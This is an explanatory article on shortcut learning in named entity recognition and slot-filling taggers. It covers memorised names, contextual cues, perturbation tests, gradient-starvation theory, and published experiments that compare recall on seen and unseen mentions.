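# Shortcut learning in sequence labelling: memorised names and contexts, failure under input perturbation, and repair by augmentation and consistency filtering

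## Sequence labelling, shortcuts and perturbations

Sequence labelling is a natural language processing task in which a program labels every word of a sentence so that other software can extract details such as names, times or prices. A news archive can use it to find the companies in an article, and a voice assistant can use it to find the departure time in a request for a train. The programs, called taggers, learn from sentences that people have labelled by hand. They often learn something narrower than their builders intended, which researchers call shortcut learning. They come to depend on the particular names and phrases in the training sentences, and they make mistakes when a user words the same request differently.

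### Labels and scores

For an input of n words, a tagger returns n labels. Names often run over several words, though, so the labels have to show where a name starts and stops as well as what kind of name it is. The usual device is the B/I/O scheme, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain on this sentence:

| Jane | Villanueva | of | United | Airlines | Holding | discussed | the | Chicago | route | . |
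|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | B-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | O | O | B-LOC | O | O |

B marks the first word of a span, I a word that continues it, and O a word outside every span. The ending of a B or I label gives the span's type, such as person, organisation or location. O needs no type, so a scheme with n types has 2n + 1 labels, or nine for four types of name.

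The B, I and O labels go back to *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning* (1995), in which Ramshaw and Marcus used them to mark noun phrases. They labelled words instead of placing brackets between them because brackets have to pair up, whereas almost any sequence of labels gives a valid set of spans. They used B only for the first word of a span that immediately followed another span. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task* uses the form that is now usual, with B on the first word of every span.

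Named entity recognition (NER) is sequence labelling of names, such as those of people, places and organisations. It is difficult partly because one name can have several types. "Washington", for example, may be a person, a sports team, a city or a government, and only the rest of the sentence shows which. Slot filling applies the same technique to requests made to a dialogue system, where the spans are the values the system needs to act. When a user asks for "a restaurant that serves indian food in the west part of town", the tagger should put B-food on "indian" and B-area on "west". A tagger can draw on the words of a labelled span, called the mention, or on everything around them, called the context.

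The standard score is F1, computed over whole spans. Precision (P) is the share of marked spans that are correct, recall (R) is the share of true spans that the tagger found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, count a span as correct only if it matches the true one exactly.

Suppose a tagger reads the sentence above, marks "Jane" alone as a person, gets "United Airlines Holding" right and misses "Chicago". One of its two marked spans is correct, so precision is 1/2. The sentence contains three spans, so recall is 1/3. F1 is then 2 × 1/2 × 1/3 divided by 5/6, which is 0.40, or 40 out of 100. Yet nine of the eleven words have the right label, an accuracy of 82%. The partly marked name counts as two errors in F1, because the tagger reported an incorrect span and missed the correct one.

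### LSTM taggers, BERT-type encoders and large language models

A long short-term memory (LSTM) tagger is a neural network that reads a sentence word by word, usually once in each direction, and keeps a running summary of what it has read. A BERT-type encoder first learns to fill in missing words in a large amount of unlabelled text. It represents each word in the context of the whole sentence, and further training on labelled sentences turns it into a tagger. A large language model generates text, and can do the same task from a written instruction by listing the values it finds.

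Most detailed work on shortcuts in slot filling used LSTM taggers, with BERT as a second setting. Large language models can also rely on shortcuts. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) summarises studies in which they relied on word overlap, position and style. Those findings are not specific to slot filling, so they are a reason to test for shortcuts there but don't show how much shortcuts would reduce performance.

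### "i need seats for 4"

*PSSAT* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which trains slot-filling taggers on machine-varied sentences, compared its tagger with one trained in the ordinary way. The ordinary tagger correctly labelled "4" as a number of people in "i need a booking for 4 people", but mislabelled it as a time in "i need seats for 4".

The rewording removed the word "people", which came directly after the number and named what was being counted. It also changed "a booking" to "seats". The user still wants to reserve 4 places. A human reader hardly notices that "people" is gone, because each seat is for one person.

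The tagger's wrong answer is plausible because "for 4" can be a time, as in a table booked for 4 o'clock. Its training data may have included many times written as numbers after short prepositions, though this is a guess. Two things changed at once, so a single wrong label cannot show which of them caused the error. Testing the same tagger on "i need a booking for 4" and "i need seats for 4 people" would begin to separate their effects.

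Semantic structure here means the relation between a value and the request it serves. In this example, 4 is the size of the party, and that stays true after the rewording. Dong and colleagues use the phrase for the way the context is put together, so in their sense the rewording damages the semantic structure but keeps the key information.

### Shortcuts, memorised names and spurious patterns

The general notion of shortcut learning comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, and they reach this definition by narrowing down the rules a model could learn. Many rules do not fit the training data. Others fit it but fail on new data of the same kind, which is overfitting. A shortcut also works on new data of the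 same kind and fails only when the data differ systematically, whereas the intended rule works on those data too.

Their toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. The experimenters had meant it to learn shape, but it had learned location, which fit the training pictures equally well.

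Researchers usually test a tagger on a randomly held-out part of the labelled sentences. This can catch overfitting but cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because the regularity that the shortcut exploits is also present in the held-out sentences. Dong and colleagues' ordinary tagger had an F1 of 95.8 on unaltered requests.

Memorisation means storing particular training items, such as which mention had which label, instead of learning a rule that covers new ones. The baseline in the CoNLL-2003 NER competition relied purely on memorisation: it only looked up names that had occurred in the training data with a single type. On English news it reached a precision of 71.91 and a recall of 50.90, for an F1 of 59.61, about two thirds of the 88.76 achieved by the best of the sixteen competing systems. One competitor used an early LSTM and got an F1 of 60.15, barely higher than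 the baseline. On German the baseline reached only 30.30, against 72.41 for the best system, so the value of memorising depends heavily on how far the test data repeat the training names.

That dependence makes a memorised name one kind of shortcut. Memorising names raises the score as long as the names recur. If none recurred, it would not help on fresh data, and under the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues it would count as overfitting rather than a shortcut.

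A phrase cue, by contrast, stores no values. The rule that a number before "people" is the size of a party works as well for 17 or 230 as for 4, whether or not those numbers occurred in training. By most standards that is successful generalisation, but the rule is still a shortcut because it cannot label the 4 in "seats for 4". Geirhos and colleagues describe such failures as generalisation in an unintended direction, which fits this case better than saying the model failed to learn.

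The difference shows when each rule meets the same four requests:

| Request | Stored item: "4" is a party size | Cue: a number before "people" is a party size | Intended rule: the number of people the request is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| a booking for 4 people | right | right | right |
| a booking for 17 people | finds nothing | right | right |
| seats for 4 | right, by luck | finds nothing | right |
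| leave after 4 | wrong | correctly stays silent | correctly stays silent |

The error in the third row suggests that the tagger depends on context, because a tagger that had memorised "4" as a party size would have labelled the four seats correctly. A memorised label would be unreliable for numbers anyway, since the same "4" can be a party size, a time or the star rating of a hotel.

A spurious pattern exists in the data whether or not any model uses it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious if it links the answer to something irrelevant to the intended task, and a shortcut as what arises when a model bases its decision on that correlation. The correlation may exist in the world. For example, waterbirds appear mostly against water, which misleads a classifier meant to base its decision on the bird. It may also come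 from the sampling, as when only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature. A tendency for bare numbers after "for" to be times could reflect how people talk, or only the habits of a few writers who produced the training sentences.

The word "people" after a number is harder to classify as a shortcut. It is good evidence of a party size, and human readers use it too, so a tagger that relies on it is arguably not taking a shortcut under the strict definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. Geirhos and colleagues use a broader notion. They discuss image classifiers that label a cat as an elephant when the picture gives it an elephant's skin. Texture is a real attribute of an object, but these networks rely on it alone and ignore shape. A tagger can rely on "people" in the same way. The broader notion is more useful to someone with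 a failing dialogue system, because the requests go wrong whether or not the strict definition counts the cue as a shortcut.

*How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) uses "spurious" for features that have no correlation with the true label. A network can still memorise such a feature by tying an accidental detail of one training example to that example's answer.

### Perturbation and distribution shift

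A perturbation is a change to the input that leaves the right answer unchanged or still possible to work out. Dong and colleagues describe it as a process that turns a sentence X with labels Y into X′ with labels Y′, where X′ must differ from X but Y′ can be the same as Y. For a fair test of robustness, they require that the tagger have no access during training to the perturbed sentences or the process that makes them. They focus on variation found in real requests, such as recognition errors, paraphrase, wordiness and clipped phrasing.

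Such a change can alter the mention or its context. When "i need to leave after 12:00" became "i need to leave after twelve", only the mention changed, and the ordinary tagger no longer found a departure time. When a polite request for a Jamaican restaurant became "find jamaican plz", the request lost most of its context but kept the mention, and the tagger labelled "jamaican plz" as a name.

Distribution shift is a difference between whole datasets. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs or labels between training and test. For example, the test data may come from speakers of another dialect or cover a new subject area. Distribution shift overlaps with perturbation, because perturbing the sentences in a test set also shifts its distribution. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and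 Yang, 2021) therefore treats both as testing on a distribution that differs from the training one, whether experimenters construct that distribution or find it.

Perturbations make errors easier to diagnose than natural shifts do, because each perturbed sentence can be compared with its original, and any new error must come from the change in wording. A naturally shifted dataset has no paired originals, so a lower F1 on it may reflect unfamiliar names, harder sentences or different annotation habits. However, perturbations vary the input only in ways somebody thought of. Wang and colleagues cite image research in which robustness to artificial shifts brought little or no robustness to natural ones, and they found the question comparatively unexplored for text.

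Perturbations also differ in what they do to the labels. These pairs come from the slot-filling test set that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*, labelled by hand:

| Original wording | Altered wording | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| get the cheap one please | get the chief one please | B-price stays in place, now on "chief" |
| a ticket for one | one ticket | B-people moves with "one" |
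| serves indian food | serves in d and food | B-food becomes B-food I-food I-food |
| a ticket for one | a ticket for me | B-people disappears |

"Seats for 4" is the same kind of case as the single ticket, because the B-people label moves from the sixth word of the request to the fifth. In the last pair, a reader can still work out that one person is travelling, but no word states the number, so there is nothing to label.

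Wang and colleagues distinguish label-preserving perturbations, after which a robust model should give the same answer, from label-changing ones, after which its answer should change. This distinction is simplest for tasks with one label per text. A tagger labels each word, so even a rewording that keeps the meaning will often change the number or order of the labels. Copying the original labels onto the new sentence would then put labels on the wrong words.

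Changes that seem to preserve the labels still need checking. Wang and colleagues report a study of several common techniques for altering text, in which a significant portion of the supposedly label-preserving results either did not preserve the label or left human raters in disagreement. The price label on "chief" in "Get the chief one please" is similarly doubtful. The annotators knew that the speaker had said "cheap", but a person who saw only the altered sentence might well not mark "chief" as a price. A tagger that leaves the word unlabelled is penalised for the speech recogniser's mistake.

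## Why training on labelled data favours memorised names and phrases

Training adjusts a tagger until it gives high probability to the labels that annotators chose. Many rules would achieve this on the training sentences, and one of the easiest to learn is to memorise the usual label of each name. When a word alone does not determine its label, such as "4" in a booking, the tagger can instead memorise a fixed phrase such as "for 4 people".

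### How stored names use up the training signal

Taggers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss of −ln p for each word, where p is the probability the tagger gives the correct label. With nine possible labels, an untrained tagger gives each a probability of about 1/9, so its loss is about 2.20 per word. Once it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient, the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The gradient on the correct label's score has size 1 − p, so it shrinks from 0.89 to 0.01 as the tagger becomes confident. It shrinks just as much whether the confidence comes from the name or from the rest of the sentence.

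Suppose "Chicago" occurs 50 times in the training sentences, 48 times as a location and twice as a sports team, which counts as an organisation. Early in training, each occurrence changes the parameters for "Chicago" and for the words around it. Nearly all the changes for "Chicago" strengthen its link to the location label. The changes for the surrounding words partly cancel, because "in" and "the" also appear before ordinary words and other types of name. The link from "Chicago" to the location label therefore grows fastest.

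A tagger that used only this link would minimise its loss by giving "location" a probability of 0.96. Its average loss on the word would then be 0.17, a 92% reduction achieved without learning anything from context. Each of the 48 ordinary occurrences would now supply a gradient of only 0.04. The two exceptions would supply 0.96 each, the only strong training signal left for learning how sentences about teams differ from sentences about cities. But the tagger can also fit these two without learning that difference, by memorising incidental details of the sentences, such as a rare word nearby.

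Memorised phrases reduce the loss in a similar way. The word "4" alone reduces it only a little, because its label varies between requests. If most party sizes in the training data come before "people", learning that cue removes most of the remaining loss, so the tagger gains little from also learning what "seats for" implies.

Many real taggers end in a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that scores the whole sequence of labels together. The gradient keeps the same form, with p as the probability that this layer gives to the label. A BERT-type tagger starts with representations that already carry context, so it does not have to learn context from nothing. The formula explains why memorising names can make a tagger learn less from context, but only experiments can measure how much less.

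### What theory adds

In research on neural networks in general, this effect is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where the most frequent features of a class slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) then proved that, when two features differ in strength, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its parameters.

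The paper illustrates this with two classes of points that a curved boundary separates well. When the experimenters shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only horizontal position. Longer training and standard remedies for overfitting did not change this. The paper also points out that starvation can help, because ignoring weaker features protects against overfitting if the test data share the dominant feature. This applies to a tagger tested on names that recur from its training data.

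A model can rely on a shortcut even when a perfectly reliable feature is available, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always gave the right answer. Another, ten times larger, agreed with the right answer in 90% of cases, and the remaining inputs were noise. The classifier got every training example right, but it scored below 40% on test data where the large input agreed with the answer only 10% of the time.

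This happens because cross-entropy training moves a linear classifier towards the smallest weights that separate the classes by a given margin. A large input needs only a small weight, so the classifier can rely on it and use the noise inputs to fit the exceptions. Puli and colleagues also prove that a classifier with the same margin on every example would use only the reliable input.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolate the effect of noise, meaning details specific to individual examples. Their model also had a shortcut that held for 90% of the training examples. Without noise, the model learned the shortcut first, then had to use the reliable feature to fit the exceptions, and eventually generalised well. With noise, it memorised the exceptions without needing the reliable feature. In the example above, that would mean storing the two odd sentences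 instead of learning what sentences about teams look like. Text is full of individual details, so a tagger can always memorise exceptions in this way. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* adds that this kind of memorisation grows with a model's error on new data.

Two papers from 2026 examine how the training procedure affects whether a network learns the intended feature or a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models each training example as a player that can push the network's parameters towards either the intended feature or the shortcut. Each example's payoff is the drop in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread among the examples, and a few examples switch at random. Early in training, the network has mostly learned the shortcut. At that stage, the intended feature may give the highest payoff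 if every example pushes towards it, but the shortcut is the safer choice while the examples are divided.

Li and colleagues prove that the population settles on the shortcut when each step uses all the training data. It settles on the intended feature when each step uses a small random batch, because the payoffs then depend on chance groupings. The proofs rest on strong assumptions, including squared loss instead of cross-entropy, two classes, and separate parts of the network for the two features. The experiment used handwritten digits whose colour matched the class 90% of the time. Accuracy was 98.06% with batches of 128 and 97.10% with all the data at once. The test images had the same link between colour and class, so this gap is weak evidence about the shortcut. Better evidence comes from the network's gradients, which grouped the images by digit after small-batch training and by colour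 after full-batch training.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, reach a less hopeful result for batch training with the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. In their problem, the answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is informative alone, but a third input usually gives the answer. The network learns this shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If exceptions to it are rare enough, the network is almost always wrong on them, even after enough training to learn the real rule had there been no shortcut. With more exceptions, the simulated networks learned the real rule but kept the shortcut in separate neurons.

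The two results do not quite contradict each other. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires batches so large that random variation between them hardly matters, and their simulations used 5,000 examples per batch, so the noise that Li and colleagues' result depends on was mostly absent. For taggers, the lesson about the frequency of exceptions looks more useful, because people usually train taggers on small batches and the taggers in the experiments below still rely heavily on names.

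### Mention coverage

How much a memorised name is worth on a test depends on mention coverage. If c is the share of test mentions that also occur in training, and a tagger finds a share s of these seen mentions and a share u of the unseen ones, its recall is

R = c × s + (1 − c) × u.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, measured coverage of 58.4% on ACE2005, a standard English benchmark, and 27% on a set of film, television, song and book titles that they built from Wikipedia. A tagger that finds every mention seen in training and 40% of the unseen ones would have a recall of 0.584 + 0.416 × 0.40, or about 75%, on ACE2005 and 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.40, or about 56%, on the Wikipedia titles. Its recall would differ by 19 points even though it is equally good at finding unseen names in both cases.

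This tagger's recall rises by six points for every ten-point increase in coverage. Randomly splitting one collection of documents tends to produce high coverage, since the same people and places recur in the news of a given period. A high score may therefore depend heavily on the choice of documents, and the simplest precaution is to report scores for seen and unseen mentions separately.

### Replacing names with random strings

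Many unseen names are easier to recognise because they share a form with other names of the same type, such as a first name plus a surname, or a street name ending in "Street". Lin and colleagues call this name regularity. They tested how much taggers depend on it by making altered versions of ACE2005 and training a new BERT tagger with a CRF layer on each.

In one version, they replaced each distinct name with a fixed random string, in both the training and the test data. Every "Putin", for instance, became "the united". This removed the regular form but kept the coverage, because a name that recurred before still recurred. In another version, every single occurrence got its own string, so that one "Putin" became "the united" and the next "which girl". That removed the coverage as well and left the tagger little but context to go on. The F1 scores were:

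| Type | Original | One string per name | One string per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 86.31 | 73.41 | 61.78 |
| Organisation | 76.49 | 44.34 | 39.40 |
| Country, city or other political unit | 80.89 | 49.71 | 33.27 |
| Facility | 69.23 | 37.96 | 32.16 |
| Other location | 40.58 | 28.24 | 18.60 |
| Weapon | 74.70 | 33.33 | 9.38 |
| Vehicle | 61.97 | 23.93 | 21.92 |
| All | 81.76 | 62.28 | 51.58 |

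Removing the regular form lowered the overall score by 19.5 points, and removing the recurrence lowered it by another 10.7, to 51.58. Context alone therefore seems to carry a good deal of information, at least about people.

These drops probably overstate the importance of names in the everyday sense, because ACE2005 also marks pronouns and common-noun phrases such as "the president". Lin and colleagues chose it for that reason, since a tagger could not otherwise tell from context whether a random string stood for a name or for a pronoun. But replacing "he" with a new random string each time removes a word that no reader would call a memorised name. Some of the loss may also come from the altered sentences being odd English, since a BERT-type encoder has learned from normal text.

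The table below splits the results by whether a mention occurred in training, to show where performance dropped. Its F1 scores are calculated from the published precision and recall, and its last row is for the Wikipedia titles in their original form.

| Data | Seen: precision / recall | Seen: F1 | Unseen: precision / recall | Unseen: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2005, original | 83.37 / 89.08 | 86.1 | 72.97 / 79.11 | 75.9 |
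| ACE2005, one string per name | 82.47 / 76.31 | 79.3 | 38.29 / 46.72 | 42.1 |
| Wikipedia titles | 87.44 / 86.30 | 86.9 | 66.59 / 71.13 | 68.8 |

The tagger coped fairly well with random strings it had seen before, but its F1 fell by 34 points on new ones. Most of its success with unseen names in the original data therefore depended on their resemblance to names it knew. Coverage also matters more when names have no common form. If recall on seen and unseen names stayed the same, a fall in coverage from 58.4% to 27% would lower overall recall by only about 3 points with the original names (from 84.9 to 81.8), but by about 9 with random strings (from 64.0 to 54.7).

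The Wikipedia titles lie between these cases. A title can be almost any phrase, such as "Gone with the Wind", and the gap between seen and unseen titles was 18 points, against 10 for the original ACE2005 mentions. Lin and colleagues say the gap was not larger because titles still have capital letters and often follow phrases such as "in the film". Every sentence in the set contains at least one title, which probably makes precision higher than it would be in use. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the weak regularity of titles may not explain the whole difference between the two gaps.

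### Does high coverage make a tagger worse at unseen names?

Lin and colleagues also draw the stronger conclusion that high coverage harms generalisation, because a tagger that can succeed by memorising frequent names neglects context. As evidence, they compare two taggers on unseen mentions. The tagger trained with one string per name had a precision of 38.29 and a recall of 46.72. The tagger trained with one string per occurrence scored higher, at 49.40 and 54.01, even though it had no recurring names to learn from. This comparison does not seem to support their explanation, although the explanation fits the theory of gradient starvation.

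The difficulty is that "unseen" covers different mentions in each condition. With one string per name, the unseen group holds only the 41.6% of mentions that were unseen to begin with. When every occurrence has its own string, almost no test mention appears in the training data, so nearly the whole test set should count as unseen. In that condition, the unseen scores of 49.40 and 54.01 give an F1 of 51.6, and the overall F1 is 51.58. The same calculation comes within one point of the overall score for people, organisations, political units and facilities. This reading is an inference from the published figures, but the agreement is hard to explain otherwise.

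The two groups therefore contain different mentions. Those that recur in ACE2005 are likely to include many pronouns, and the sentence around a pronoun often makes clear that a person belongs there. These mentions count as unseen only in the condition that did better. If the tagger trained on one string per occurrence found about 59% of the originally seen mentions, it must have found about 46.7% of the others, the same rate as the tagger it appeared to outperform.

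Precision is skewed too. An ordinary phrase that a tagger wrongly marks is often absent from the training mentions, so the error tends to fall in the unseen group. With one string per name, the published rates imply about 408 wrong spans per 1,000 test mentions. Of these, 313 fall in the unseen group, which has only 194 correct spans. With one string per occurrence, there are more wrong spans, about 553, but the unseen group has 540 correct ones, which raises its precision.

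The experiment supports the claim that high coverage hides poor generalisation. High coverage may also harm generalisation, but testing this stronger claim would require scoring both taggers on the same originally unseen mentions, which no one has yet done.

Lin and colleagues also tested how many sentences a tagger needs to learn context. They kept only a share of the training sentences, duplicated them, and inserted other names of the same type, so that all the names remained in the training data. Keeping more than 30% of the sentences did not noticeably improve F1 for people, organisations and political units, but F1 for facilities, which were rarer, continued to rise. When they removed sentences without reinserting the lost names, F1 rose steadily with the amount of data. On the Wikipedia titles, gains were small beyond 3,000 training sentences.

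They conclude that a moderate number of sentences is enough to learn contexts, and that further data mainly supplies names. But the test set still had its usual names, so the curve could also be flat because the tagger relied on names and gained little from new contexts.

### Word identity against context

In *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) instead left the text unchanged and restricted what the tagger could read. Some taggers got only the word they had to label, others only the words around it. The F1 scores below are calculated over single words, not whole spans, so they are not comparable with those of Lin and colleagues. The taggers in the Wikipedia column were trained on CoNLL-2003 news.

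| What the tagger could use | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, word and context | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| Lookup table of training words | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| Pretrained word vectors, word only | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| LSTM, context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| BERT, word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

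On all three datasets, the context-only LSTM did worse than a plain lookup table. The pretrained vectors did better than the table because training on a large amount of text places similar names close together. "Austria" and "germany" are near "france", for example, so a tagger trained on one country's name can recognise others. In effect, pretraining lengthens the list of known names. Coverage of names in the training data also mattered. About 64% of the name words in the two news test sets had occurred in training, but only 42% of those in the Wikipedia text.

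The context-only figures overstate how informative context is, because "context" here means everything except the one word being tagged. For the surname in "Jane Villanueva", it includes "Jane". BERT's context-only score is also biased in the opposite direction, because Agarwal and colleagues hid words only at test time and the tagger had not been trained on sentences with hidden words.

Agarwal and colleagues also built an LSTM with two adjustable gates, one scaling information from the word and the other scaling information from its context. On name words, the context gate averaged 0.906 whether the answer was right or wrong, while the word gate averaged 0.831 on right answers and 0.651 on wrong ones. They take this as a sign of over-reliance on the word. The result is suggestive, but unfamiliar names could both lower the word gate and cause errors without the lower gate causing the errors.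 A gate's value also does not measure how much its input affects the answer.

Context can also provide shortcuts. In the CoNLL-2003 test data, 32% of organisation names appeared in sports results, in a pattern like "France 0 Italy 1". In the MUC-6 test data, 35% of person names followed a title such as "Mr." A tagger can learn patterns specific to one news source without getting any better at interpreting sentences.

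### What people can infer from context

If context seldom determines the type of a name, it makes sense for a tagger to rely on the name itself. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked annotators to identify the type of a single hidden word from the rest of its sentence. They chose 20 cases that the context-only LSTM had got right and 200 that it had got wrong. The annotators' majority answer was correct in 17 of the 20 and in 47 of the 200. In another 111 of the 200, the majority chose a wrong type, and the remaining 42 had no majority.

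The researchers chose the 200 cases for their difficulty, so the low figure does not apply to text in general. The context-only LSTM found about 52% of the name words in CoNLL-2003. Weighting the two samples accordingly suggests that people could work out the type a little more than half the time. This estimate is rough because one sample was tiny and both included words that were not names.

Annotators who saw only the word labelled 132 of the same 200 cases correctly, though the selection of cases favoured the word. Their errors included labelling "Philadelphia" as a location where the text meant the sports team. People who see a name like that without its sentence make the same mistake as a tagger that has memorised the name's usual type.

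Taggers leave some contextual evidence unused. The context-only LSTM and the context-only BERT tagger made different errors on CoNLL-2003, and a system that always picked the right answer when either tagger had it would score 83.7, against 59.8 for the better of the two. No real system could always pick correctly, so 83.7 is an upper bound. BERT was also right in about half of the cases where the annotators failed. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that similar contexts appeared in its training data, in which case some of this success may come from the news source's conventions.

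### When relying on a name is a fault

These results support a serious objection to calling name knowledge a shortcut. Many sentences do not give enough context to determine a name's type. Lin and colleagues give the example of a short post that praises "La La Land" without saying that it is a film, so a reader must already know the title. Agarwal and colleagues note that the most successful NER systems, old and new, use long lists of known names. Training a tagger to ignore such knowledge would make it worse.

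A single sentence may reveal little about an entity. *IRC-Bench* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could identify a person, place or other entity from a reminiscence that never named it. The model succeeded in 33.5% of cases with the full text and in 12.9% with one sentence. Naming the exact entity is far harder than giving its type, so these rates do not carry over to NER, but they show how much can depend on text that a sentence-level tagger does not receive.

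*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) contrasts memorising that Paris is the capital of France, which is useful, with memorising who is president of the United States, which is harmful because the answer changes. Most names keep their entity type, but a new film can take the name of a city. A separate list of names is easier to correct than associations stored in a tagger's parameters, which is an argument for storing names separately. Lin and colleagues similarly suggest learning contexts from a moderate number of sentences and taking names from other sources.

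Relying on a name is a fault when the rest of the sentence settles the type and the tagger still labels according to the name. Agarwal and colleagues give examples such as "My name is X" and "The CEO of X resigned", where X must be a person in the first and an organisation in the second. A tagger that marks "Washington" as a location in the second sentence, or misses an unfamiliar company there, has relied on the name over the context, which is better evidence. Swapping names in such sentences tests for this fault directly, whereas an error on an ambiguous sentence proves little.

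By this standard, the 2020 experiments show that LSTM and BERT taggers depend heavily on names, but only part of that dependence is a fault. The results may also not apply to newer systems, since *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) concluded that large language models do not rely on memorised labels for this task.

Memorising values is harder to justify in slot filling. The name "Boston" identifies a city, but not whether the user wants to leave from there or travel to it. If most training requests departed from Boston, a tagger may learn to label the name as the departure city. It will then mislabel a request for a ticket to Boston, even though the word "to" makes the label clear. The same standard applies to phrases. Relying on the word "people" is a fault only when the remaining words are enough to determine the label, as they are in "i need seats for 4".

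## How to test what a trained tagger relies on

An overall F1 score does not show whether a tagger recognised "Chicago" from the name itself or from the rest of the sentence. A tester can find out by grouping the test mentions and scoring each group, or by altering the sentences and checking which labels change. Grouping needs no new data, so it makes sense to start there.

### Score seen and unseen mentions separately

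One test compares the tagger's recall on seen mentions, whose exact words also occur as a mention in the training data, with its recall on unseen ones. A large gap suggests that the tagger has memorised names. Recall suits this comparison better than F1 because F1 also counts false alarms, which fall mostly in the unseen group.

*Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva, 2017) applied this test to three older taggers on news, broadcasts, telephone calls, web text and tweets. Between 35% and 93% of the mentions were unseen, depending on the test set. Stanford NER, a widely used CRF tagger, had an average F1 of 83.8 on seen mentions and 48.1 on unseen ones. CRFSuite, a plainer CRF tagger, had 75.0 and 45.6. Most of the gap came from recall, which for CRFSuite fell from 67.2 to 37.3, while precision fell from 89.6 to 74.4. The paper scored only the taggers'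 answers on true mentions, which inflates precision because it leaves out false alarms elsewhere.

The averages for the third tagger, SENNA, are not usable. On at least three test sets, its published scores for unseen mentions are identical to Stanford NER's scores for seen mentions, which looks like a copying error. Scores for small groups can also be unreliable. One set of tweets contained only 13 seen mentions, so one more correct answer would raise recall on them by almost eight points.

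A lookup tagger, which gives each string its most frequent label from the training data, offers an even quicker check. Across the 19 test sets used by Augenstein and colleagues, the published F1 scores of the lookup tagger and Stanford NER have a correlation of only about 0.58, although they conclude that the lookup score consistently predicts how well trained taggers will do. On one set of broadcast news, lookup scored 23.6 and Stanford NER 85.8. A high lookup score shows that a test set rewards memorised names, but not that a particular tagger relies on them.

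Splitting mentions only into seen and unseen also hides partial overlap. "Jane Villanueva" counts as unseen even if "Jane" occurs in dozens of training names. In *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020) therefore added a group of partly seen mentions, which share at least one content word with a training mention of the same type. They trained LSTM taggers on CoNLL-2003 news and tested them on the same kind of news, on the more varied OntoNotes collection, and on WNUT, a set of tweets and web comments. One tagger used GloVe vectors, which represent a word identically in every sentence, and another used representations from BERT.

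| Test data | Mentions | Share | F1 with GloVe | F1 with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | seen | 52% | 95.1 | 95.7 |
| | partly seen | 20% | 85.3 | 88.8 |
| | new | 28% | 81.1 | 82.2 |
| OntoNotes | seen | 42% | 93.7 | 95.1 |
| | partly seen | 28% | 73.0 | 82.9 |
| | new | 30% | 57.4 | 73.5 |
| WNUT | seen | 7% | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| | partly seen | 14% | 46.3 | 56.3 |
| | new | 78% | 13.3 | 32.4 |

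On CoNLL-2003, the gap between seen and new mentions is almost the same for the two taggers, at 14.0 and 13.5 points. On OntoNotes, it widens to 36.3 points with GloVe but only 21.6 with BERT. Testing only on familiar news would have missed most of BERT's advantage, which is a good reason to also score seen and new mentions separately on text from another domain.

On WNUT, even seen names score below 60, so unfamiliar names cannot be the only problem. When scores on seen and unseen mentions fall together, the change of genre probably causes much of the drop.

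Newer models still show the gap. In *Padārtha*, Sarkar, Ray and colleagues (2026) labelled names in the Sanskrit epic *Mahābhārata* and built a test set in which half of the mentions were unseen. The models they fine-tuned, including language models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, had far lower recall on unseen names than on seen ones. When a name could have several types, the models tended to assign its most common type. Sarkar and colleagues chose verses with rare names, so the overall scores probably understate the models' performance on the whole epic.

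### Why unseen mentions sometimes score higher

Augenstein and colleagues also trained their taggers on OntoNotes news and tested them on the other collections. Stanford NER's average F1 gap between seen and unseen mentions shrank from 35.7 points to 3.8 (54.4 on seen mentions, 50.6 on unseen). Nearly all of this change came from worse results on seen mentions, so a small gap does not prove that a tagger generalises well.

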